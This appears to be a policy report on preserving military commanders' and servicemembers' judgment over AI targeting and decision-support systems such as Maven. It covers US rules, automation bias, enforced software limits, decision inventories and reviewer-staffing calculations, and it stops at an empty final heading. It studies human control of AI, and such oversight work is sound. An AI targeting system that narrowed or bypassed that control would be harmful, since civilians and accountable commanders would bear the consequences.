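# Keeping military commanders and servicemembers in charge of AI advice and AI-enforced limits: interface design, training and testing

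## What discretion is and how an AI system can narrow it

Armed forces increasingly plan and fight with decision support systems, which are software that analyses information and recommends or ranks options while a person makes the decision. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, covers uses from picking targets to deciding whom to detain and for how long. Other military software applies enforced limits, which are rules that the program carries out itself by blocking, forcing or refusing an action. Both affect discretion, the practical ability of a commander or servicemember to choose among lawful actions, and to refuse unlawful ones, on their own judgment. Much of that ability depends on work done years earlier in a program office, where a program manager, the official responsible for a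 system's cost, schedule and performance, writes the requirements and accepts the product from the supplier. Specialists in human systems integration advise on fitting the equipment, staffing and training to the people who will use the system.

Suppose a staff officer in an operations centre receives a list of forty targets ranked by software. The software labels the first target a warehouse, outlines it on a satellite image, and proposes an aircraft, a bomb and a direction of approach. The officer has about a minute to decide. In principle, the officer can approve the strike, pick another weapon or target, wait for a better look, or refuse because the building is plainly a clinic.

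The scene is invented, but US forces use software much like this. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the main American example, which the data company Palantir builds. Computer-vision models draw boxes around potential targets in live video, an algorithm proposes and ranks the units that could strike them, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a Pentagon demonstration in which moving a detection into the targeting workflow took a "left click, right click, left click". Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average is a poor guide to how long anyone looked at a given target, since many people worked in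 parallel and planners had probably prepared part of the list beforehand.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. By that standard, the officer in the scene would have made the final decision even after clicking "approve" without reading the entry. To have discretion, the officer must also be realistically able to choose the other answers within that minute.

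### Choosing, waiting and refusing

Most discretion consists of choosing among lawful options. An operator at a screen judges whether a blurred shape is a launcher or a lorry. A staff officer later decides which few candidate plans, or courses of action, to put to the commander, who picks one. The operator's choice is the smallest of the three, but the other two depend on it.

Holding fire is different because someone decides to wait even though the law and their orders allow force. Rules of engagement, the orders stating when and how force may be used, often permit a strike without requiring one. A drone crew with permission to strike a vehicle may wait until it leaves a crowded street. The ICRC notes that US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties recognises this "tactical patience" as a technique. A commander can delay a whole operation, while a pilot or operator can usually delay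 only their own part, briefly, and will have to explain why.

Servicemembers of every rank have a duty, as well as the freedom, to refuse unlawful orders. In *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's General Counsel, told all servicemembers to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war". *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) links the rule to the My Lai massacre of Vietnamese villagers in 1968 and the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley. After that case, a subordinate could not use orders as a defense if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful.

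The threshold for refusing an order is high. According to Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Australian law lets a soldier presume that a superior's order is lawful unless it is clearly illegal, and requires the soldier to seek clarification when the order is ambiguous. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook*, a reference work for lawyers who advise American troops, warns of "significant penalties and career injury" for refusing wrongly. Campbell (2026), in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, reports that troops who refuse to carry out US strikes on alleged drug boats could face serious consequences. Procedures for questioning an order therefore matter a good deal, because they give soldiers an option besides obeying or refusing and risking a court martial.

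AI advice makes the test of clear illegality harder to apply. An order to shoot captive villagers is plainly illegal, but a pilot told to strike a set of coordinates cannot judge legality from the order alone. If the coordinates came from software, the pilot and perhaps the commander cannot see why they were chosen. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing at least 168 people by Iran's count. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the school was on a US target list. That report does not establish whether a person or a program put it there. In either case, someone who received only the coordinates would have seen nothing clearly illegal in the order. Walker-Munro concludes that people must be able to take reasonable steps to check what a system tells them before anyone issues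 the order. The duty to refuse therefore depends partly on what information the system's designers make available.

### Why armed forces want people to have discretion

The military argument for discretion predates computers. Mission command is the doctrine that commanders state their intent and leave subordinates free to decide how to achieve it. The Department of the Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to Prussian reformers who saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. According to the manual, no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with how many there are. It also quotes a 1905 Army regulation, "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate," which could apply equally to an AI system's ranked list.

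The doctrine allows less freedom in some operations than in others. Air assaults and breaches of obstacles need tight coordination, so commanders control them more closely than a pursuit. Commanders also reserve some decisions for themselves. Under the manual, they can delegate authority but "cannot delegate responsibility".

The law also places responsibility on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC holds that a human must judge, for example, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law. US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets its own requirements for human judgment. In the Lieber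 Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl cautions that lawyers tend to picture this human as rational, unbiased and in control of the technology. A tired officer with one minute to decide does not fit that description, and a system that only such an ideal person could use lawfully has a design problem.

Discretion also lets people act on local knowledge. Captain Theo Lipsky, in the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint*, describes how a model might take incomplete reports, fill the gaps with a familiar pattern and confidently predict an enemy move that a sergeant on the spot can see is not happening. That knowledge is useful only if the sergeant, or an officer who listens to the sergeant, can act on it.

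### How software narrows it

Software can shape the options before anyone decides. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven identified the unit best placed to hit each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by CSIS, said this work previously ran through "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. That process was slow, but it gave several people a chance to notice that something was wrong. The ICRC warns that merging many steps into a single output can leave the human able only to approve or reject it, which amounts to deciding whether to trust the system.

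Greipl compares the effect to Google Maps and Netflix's "top picks", which steer people who feel that they are choosing freely. The system's assumptions can be hard to see. In her example, a system that looks for threats by the way people walk may flag a civilian with a disability, because the training data contained few people who move like that. In the warehouse scene, a table that compares strike options by flying time, distance and fuel has no row for "wait an hour" unless a designer adds one. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue more broadly in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that political and ethical choices can become part of a system's architecture, where commanders cannot see them.

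Somebody has to filter the information, though, and Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that good filtering strengthens mission command. They cite research finding that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. In their opening scene, a Ukrainian captain sees the one alert that matters to him and requests a strike without asking headquarters to interpret it. Their argument seems right but incomplete. An officer with more video feeds than he can follow also has little discretion. But if a human analyst had done the filtering, the captain could have telephoned to ask what had been left out, and a program has to offer some equivalent.

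Shared software can also move decisions upwards. Matei and Reed concede that senior commanders who can see everything may be tempted to supervise tactical decisions too closely. Captain Stephanie Albanese warns, in a paper summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, that commanders with the same live data as their forward units may see less need to delegate. Lipsky makes the subtler point that if every lieutenant consults the same model, the army has centralised its thinking even though no general ordered it.

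Deference can also defeat discretion, even when the screen shows every option. Automation bias means following automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. It includes failing to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment, as when someone ignores weather forecasts after one bad one and goes by the look of the sky. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A shopper relies appropriately on a self-checkout by normally trusting it but noticing when it charges twice for the milk.

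Staff officers may lack the independent knowledge they need to check an AI system's output. The ICRC reads Holland Michel's analysis as saying that users of complex systems may be willing to examine the output but unable to. A high volume of output makes this worse. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026), former officials said that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Rates of automation bias vary greatly with the task and setting, so the term alone does not show how serious the problem is in a given command post.

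An enforced limit blocks an action whether or not the officer agrees with it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research body at the US National Defense University, argues that legal and policy constraints are more effective when designers build them into models, interfaces and workflows instead of leaving them to occasional outside review. For example, a targeting program might refuse any coordinates inside a protected zone around a hospital. This limit can stop an unlawful strike that a hurried officer would have approved, but it can also block a lawful one if the hospital has moved and the map is out of date. An override is a person's act of rejecting a recommendation or setting aside an enforced limit. If the system doesn't allow one, discretion over the strike passes from the officer to whoever wrote the rule.

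Whoever sets a limit may not be in the armed forces. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model supplied Maven's language functions, refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms allowing "any lawful use" and labelled the company a supply chain risk, as CSIS recounts. A contract term becomes an enforced limit only when somebody builds it into the software. But the dispute was about who decides which lawful actions remain available, and program managers will face that question again with every supplier.

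### When human judgment is the weaker part

Even without advice from software, people misidentify targets, hesitate and commit crimes such as the My Lai massacre. Lipsky grants that officers "need no help from machines to spook at a nonexistent enemy". Human delay also gets people killed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. Requiring an analyst to approve each of those warnings would preserve some discretion but might kill aircrews. Refusal can be dangerous too, and Shulkitas calls a force that is swift to refuse "a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity".

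None of this shows that a particular system corrects human error. The best public figure for Maven's productivity, again from CSIS, is that about 20 people in an exercise matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure measures labour and speed. The evidence on civilian harm is thinner and less encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Harm rose when the technology arrived, though this does not prove that the software caused the rise.

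The goal is discretion that improves decisions or keeps a needed check, and a high number of overrides is poor evidence of either. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations to strike, of which 90 are sound and 10 are wrong. One officer overrides 30 of them, 8 wrong and 22 sound, and so makes 76 correct decisions. A colleague overrides only 6, all of them wrong, and makes 96 correct decisions. Approving everything unread would have produced 90. But the first officer let through only 2 wrong strikes, while the colleague let through 4. The first officer's record is therefore better if a wrong strike is more than eleven times as bad as a missed sound one. Many people would accept that ratio if the wrong strike would hit a school. For a warning to a pilot under fire, rejecting a sound recommendation is probably worse than following a wrong one.

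In combat, nobody knows at the time which ten recommendations were wrong, so trainers and testers use seeded errors, wrong recommendations that they insert deliberately to see whether people catch them. They can do this in an operational test, where typical users try the system under realistic conditions before it is fielded. Refusal needs separate treatment even in these tests. A crew might go a whole career without receiving a clearly unlawful order, and the ability to refuse one would still be worth keeping.

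### Judgment over a career

A system that passes every such test could still gradually weaken officers' moral judgment. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, base this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and act on it. People acquire this ability by deliberating repeatedly, much as they become brave by doing brave things. An officer who repeatedly accepts the machine's answer develops a habit of deferring instead. Ringquist and Thompson think this "moral deskilling" can happen even if the machine's answers are better than the officer's own would have been. They do not recommend ignoring the tools, and they write that someone who routinely passes up useful help may lack prudence.

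Brittain-Hale and Soldaat draw a similar conclusion from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who described the commander's *coup d'œil*, a trained ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. They think commanders build this ability through practice and gradually lose it through deference.

Both arguments are plausible but mostly philosophical. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israeli targeting in Gaza but explicitly decline to judge whether the officers involved lost any skill, and neither article follows officers over a career to measure the effect. Timing makes this difficult for a program manager, because a lieutenant who approves ranked lists today may command a brigade in twenty years and will have to recognise a bad recommendation with whatever judgment they have developed by then.

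## What US rules require of a program office

A program manager must satisfy several written rules before fielding a system. The most important is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 policy. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It also covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, as when a crew fires a homing missile at a particular ship. Designers of both must enable commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force.

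The heads of the military departments and defence agencies formally hold most of the duties. In practice, the program office does much of the work by turning the clauses into contract requirements, arranging tests and collecting the evidence.

### Interfaces, training and tests

Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that is "readily understandable" to trained operators. It should show, for example, which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take itself. The interface must also give operators transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. A supplier could meet all these requirements with a screen that gives an officer no quick way to compare a recommended target with an alternative. The requirements suit someone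 who needs to know what a weapon is doing, but an officer weighing a recommendation also needs to see its basis in time to use it.

The training clauses require the services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and procedures well enough to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. The services must also review their training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it. Commanders who act on operators' reports are therefore supposed to understand the system, but only the operators have to be certified.

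Testing must be realistic whichever acquisition route a program takes, including for fast-track prototypes headed for operational use. After the initial operational test, further changes need enough retesting to show that critical safety features still work. The directive's definition of "failure" lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes, so testers can treat a confusing screen as a possible cause of a wrong strike. Under the same definition, minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets, so a program can't make a weapon acceptable simply by having it refuse to fire.

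### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In this second review, the officials must verify that interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment.

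That is the directive's clearest requirement for proof about people, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it, as are some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. An exempt program should still document why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, now requires the secretary to tell Congress of any such waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, the system and the expected duration.

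Program managers have few public examples to follow. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that before the 2023 rewrite, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw it, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. The Pentagon did not say whether any system had been through the review when DefenseScoop (2023) later asked.

### No rule requires a human "in the loop"

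Directive 3000.09 never uses the phrase "in the loop", though many people believe that US policy requires a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack. Pentagon officials sometimes encourage this belief. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who claimed that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same misconception about the earlier version.

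The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgment, in the directive's sense, means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target, even if they never see the tank that the drone hits. The directive does not forbid such a weapon, though it would need senior review. But an "approve" button does not satisfy the directive if the person pressing it has no basis for a decision.

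### The gap for software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which is roughly weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to make them self-sufficient. This makes it unclear whether the directive covers the Maven targeting software.

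The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out potential targets to operators or to prioritise selected targets. The directive therefore applies when that function runs in a missile launcher's fire-control computer. But if a separate program supplies the same function to a headquarters that directs many weapons, the program's manager can argue that the product is an information system. If it is, none of the directive's clauses on interfaces, training and testing would bind the program, even though the officer looking at the ranked list faces much the same decision in both cases.

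CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Senator Ruben Gallego raised the same gap as a matter of troops' safety. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire, and his question covered systems that recommend targets.

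Until the matter is settled, a program manager would do well to get an early written legal opinion on whether the product counts as part of a weapon system. Meeting the interface and training clauses anyway is probably cheaper than redesigning the product after an adverse ruling.

### Rules that reach decision support

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, dates from April 2022 and covers more than weapons. It requires programs to consider equipment design together with staffing, training, safety and other human needs. Staffing matters for a ranked target list because the time an officer has for each entry depends on how many officers the unit has, as well as on the screen. The instruction sets no standard for discretion, but it gives a program manager grounds to ask for workload studies and user trials. Its status at the end of 2026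 is unconfirmed, so anyone citing it in a contract should first check the Pentagon's list of current issuances.

The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, also cover AI in general. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and call for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Their future is uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Pentagon order telling vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

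The January 2026 AI strategy, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, calls for the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Suppose a program office spends three months measuring how well officers catch errors in a model's recommendations, and the supplier then releases a successor. The new model may make fewer mistakes but explain them more persuasively, so the old results may not apply to it, and the office would have about a month to check.

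If the product counts as a weapon system, the retesting clauses in Directive 3000.09 apply, and Congress must be notified of any waiver under that directive. The notification law would not cover a waiver of another testing rule for stand-alone decision-support software. A program manager who receives such a waiver should at least record which tests the office skipped and who accepted the risk.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

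The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers all AI technologies that national security agencies adopt, so it applies to decision support systems whether or not they are part of a weapon. The memorandum's assurance clause requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate in accordance with law and policy. It also bars arrangements that let a vendor disable a system without government approval.

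The most relevant of these terms is controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A program could reasonably show this with logs of rejected recommendations and a demonstration that staff can correct a recurring error. But it could also meet the definition by having engineers in another building monitor the software, even if the officer at the screen could only approve its recommendations. The memorandum does not require human judgment over the use of force.

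Its accountability clause is also narrower than the heading suggests. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for "these obligations", which in context are duties concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a broader aim of preserving clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. A program manager will need another source for a rule on who answers for a mistaken strike.

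The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. The memorandum also ordered a training curriculum and standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. White House officials were to review the test methods before any publication, and some may be classified. In a program office with 30 days to field a model, work on safeguards takes time away from fielding. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards without trading one for the other, which may still hold for the department as a whole.

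### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews afterwards. A search in December found no published revision, so the department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without releasing it. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that notice need not be public.

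Crowell & Moring thought a revision could radically alter the American approach. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. For now, the 2023 text is the best available basis for requirements, and a program manager should ask the Pentagon's policy office in writing whether a successor is in force.

### The Senate bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make human judgment a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or terminate an action, and would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would create a repository for failures and near misses.

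The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to that effect.

Another part of the draft may matter more for decision support. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This could cover software that Directive 3000.09 does not. Enforcement is a weak point because the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that covered systems work under realistic conditions, and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

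None of this was law in early December. Both chambers released versions of the bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they still differed. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, described the House committee's text as final. The June provisions may not have survived the negotiations, so a program manager should check the enacted bill before basing a contract on them. Records of why software selected a target are worth keeping in any case.

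### What allies have agreed

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text launched by the United States, is more specific about training than Directive 3000.09. It calls for training people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias", which the US directive never mentions. The declaration also explicitly includes decision support systems. It had been endorsed by 58 states by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 policy on defence AI, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one.

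### Is "appropriate" too vague?

Defenders of the wording argue that no fixed level of human judgment could suit every weapon. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between types of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a staff planning to strike a bridge may have days. Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters meant the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a policy on AI can be out of date in six months. Supporters who spoke to Breaking Defense liked the 2023 revision because it clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

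Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the revision changed little, but called it an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal and security risks. The Arms Control Association complains more narrowly that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. If a supplier delivers a ranked list that officers cannot properly assess, the phrase gives a program manager no threshold for rejecting the product. The Senate draft also leaves human judgment undefined.

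Flexible wording across the department can work if somebody writes a specific standard for each system. Directive 3000.09 partly provides for this by directing officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI ethical principles. One testable requirement for a list of forty targets might be that a trained officer, working at the planned pace, can open the evidence behind any entry and reject or postpone it without losing the rest of the list. An air-defence gun would need a different requirement. The critics' objection holds for any program that merely copies the directive's phrase into a contract, which a program exempt from senior review could easily do.

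| Text | Duty for the program office | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023), weapon systems only | Design the interface, training and tests so that people can exercise appropriate judgment | A written standard for this system, training certificates and results of realistic tests with typical users |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Obtain both approvals, or document the exemption | Signed approvals and a demonstration of human judgment, or a written determination |
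| Instruction 5000.95 (2022), status to be confirmed | Plan equipment, staffing and training together | Workload studies and user trials at wartime pace |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Field new models quickly | A record of what the office retested, what it skipped and who approved the waiver |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Make the system reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Test results, logs and a demonstration that staff can correct errors |
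| Senate defence bill, June draft, not law as of 8 December 2026 | Would require supervision, a means of intervention and records of target selection | None yet, though early prototypes can already keep the records |

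## Choosing which decisions stay with people and giving them time to decide

Directive 3000.09 leaves each program to work out what "appropriate" human judgment means for its own system. Listing the decisions involved is a good first step, because many happen well before anyone presses "approve".

A 2019 raid in Syria shows how early this can be. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the US operation against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at al-Baghdadi's compound. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military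 rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

A person ordered that attack, but software had brought the vehicle to the commander's attention. Somebody had presumably also chosen how confident the model had to be before it reported a vehicle. With a low threshold, the model reports more farm trucks to the commander, while a high one may hide a real enemy. Choosing between those mistakes is a military judgment, even if it looks like a technical setting.

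### Making an inventory of decisions

A program office can build its inventory as follows, ideally before it signs a contract:

1. List every decision between sensing and action. Include where the sensors look, what the software discards, how it ranks the rest, how confident it must be before it reports something, and how long a database entry stays valid. Interview the supplier's engineers as well as the operators, who may never have seen some of the settings.
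2. Name who holds each decision today. Watch the staff at work, since an organisation chart may credit a colonel with a choice that a default setting makes.
3. Mark the decisions that need judgment about values or context.
4. Assign each decision to software, a person or both. If the answer is "both", write down which part each one does, or everybody will assume that somebody else is checking.
5. Set a minimum review time for each human decision and list the information the person needs.
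6. Write each line as a requirement, with a test that the system could fail.

For the third step, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Software can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a building. It can also predict what the enemy will do, but no amount of computing removes the uncertainty, and a person should decide how much to risk on that prediction.

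Part of the inventory for the invented warehouse strike might look like this:

| Decision | Who may hold it today | Judgment needed | Better assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to point cameras and drones | Intelligence staff | What matters to the mission | Person |
| How confident the model must be before it reports an object | The supplier's default setting | Whether a miss is worse than a false alarm | Both: the commander sets the threshold and software applies it |
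| Whether an old record of a building is still right | Nobody | Whether the building's use has changed | Both: software flags old records and an analyst checks them |
| What to leave off the list | A software filter | What counts as relevant | Both: software filters and an analyst samples what it removed |
| How to order the list | A ranking formula | Which effects the commander wants first | Both: the commander sets priorities and software sorts |
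| Which aircraft can reach the target | Software | Very little | Software |
| Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | The commander, with a legal adviser | Values and context | Person |
| Whether to strike, wait or refuse | The officer at the screen | Values and context | Person |

The commander in the second row can choose a setting by comparing test results, without understanding the model's statistics. The supplier can run the software on old footage at several settings and report, for each one, how many real launchers it missed and how many lorries it mistook for launchers.

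General-purpose language models make the inventory harder to complete. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. An office might list "summarise intelligence reports" as the model's use, then find staff asking it which report to believe. The inventory should therefore state the permitted uses, and someone should review it after observing what staff ask the model.

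### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe how much a machine does on a scale of levels. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose a five-level scale for military AI:

- At level 1, software gathers data, recognises patterns and makes recommendations, and a person decides.
- At level 2, it also ranks options and shapes courses of action.
- At level 3, it carries out limited tasks while a person oversees it and can step in.
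- At level 4, it selects and carries out actions on its own within a mission that people have defined and authorised.
- At level 5, it adapts and directs itself across complex environments, and people exercise control mainly through doctrine and testing beforehand.

The scale is useful because the human's job changes from one level to the next. An officer using a level 2 system has to question the assumptions behind its ranking, and so needs a way to see them. For level 3, Annett and Giordano call for structured intervention points and enforced review cycles, because they think passive monitoring is not enough. A program manager who finds a level 4 function in a product sold as level 2 should first ask the supplier about it.

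But each line of the inventory needs its own level, because one product can operate at different levels for different tasks. The warehouse software might rank targets at level 2 while discarding video on its own, which is closer to level 4.

The scale also doesn't account for time. A ranked list is level 2 whether the officer has twenty minutes or twenty seconds for each entry. Annett and Giordano partly acknowledge this when they write that risk rises because human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They report no trial of the scale with real staff, so it is more useful as a set of prompts than as a measure of safety.

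### How fast Maven worked in the Iran campaign

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The pace of strikes then fell. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If they hit 1,000 on the first day, they averaged about 410 a day after that. Kane and Chaudhry give a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, but one target can take several strikes, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

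They also cite a book, *Project Maven*, for the claim that the program has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day, which would be one every 17 seconds. The number is hard to interpret because listing a target takes far less work than checking or striking it. A program manager can still calculate how many people a proper review would have needed at the first day's pace.

### How many reviewers the pace requires

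Suppose that 1,000 targets arrive in a day, one every 86 seconds, and that a proper review takes 20 minutes. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and a real program should time its own analysts. The staffing then follows:

- 1,000 targets × 20 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours of work
- 333 hours ÷ 24 hours = 13.9, so 14 reviewers must be on duty at all times
- 14 reviewers × 3 eight-hour shifts = 42 people

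Forty-two is the minimum because it assumes that nobody eats, briefs a replacement or takes a day off. If reviewers can spend only six hours of each shift on reviews, the unit needs 19 on duty and 57 in all. Targets also arrive in bunches. If 400 come up in one four-hour period, the unit needs 34 reviewers during those hours.

The calculation also covers only one kind of reviewer. If every strike also needs ten minutes of a lawyer's time, seven lawyers have to be on duty at all times. A unit with two lawyers will either limit its strikes to the number they can review or stop consulting them.

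The next table shows what happens to 1,000 targets a day when there are fewer reviewers:

| Reviewers on duty | Time available if they review every target | Targets reviewed if each gets 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 minutes | All 1,000 |
| 7 | 10 minutes | 504 |
| 3 | 4 minutes 19 seconds | 216 |
| 1 | 86 seconds | 72 |

With seven reviewers on duty, a commander can halve the review time for each target, leave 496 targets waiting at the end of the day, or let those 496 through without review. For a short while, the commander could also have the same 21 people work sixteen hours a day. If nobody makes the choice deliberately, review time will probably shrink, because everyone can see a backlog, while a hurried approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

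In the Maven exercise, a 20-person cell matched a much larger one. If those 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and did nothing else for an eight-hour shift, each target would get 9.6 minutes of one person's time.

Planners can reduce the load by reviewing fixed targets, such as bridges and bases, before a war starts. If half of the 1,000 targets had already passed a full review and needed only a five-minute recheck, nine reviewers on duty would be enough. A unit can also sort targets by risk, giving a long review to anything near homes and a short one to a radar in the desert. Both methods depend on accurate records, however, and the Minab strike shows what can happen when a record is out of date.

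### The Minab school strike

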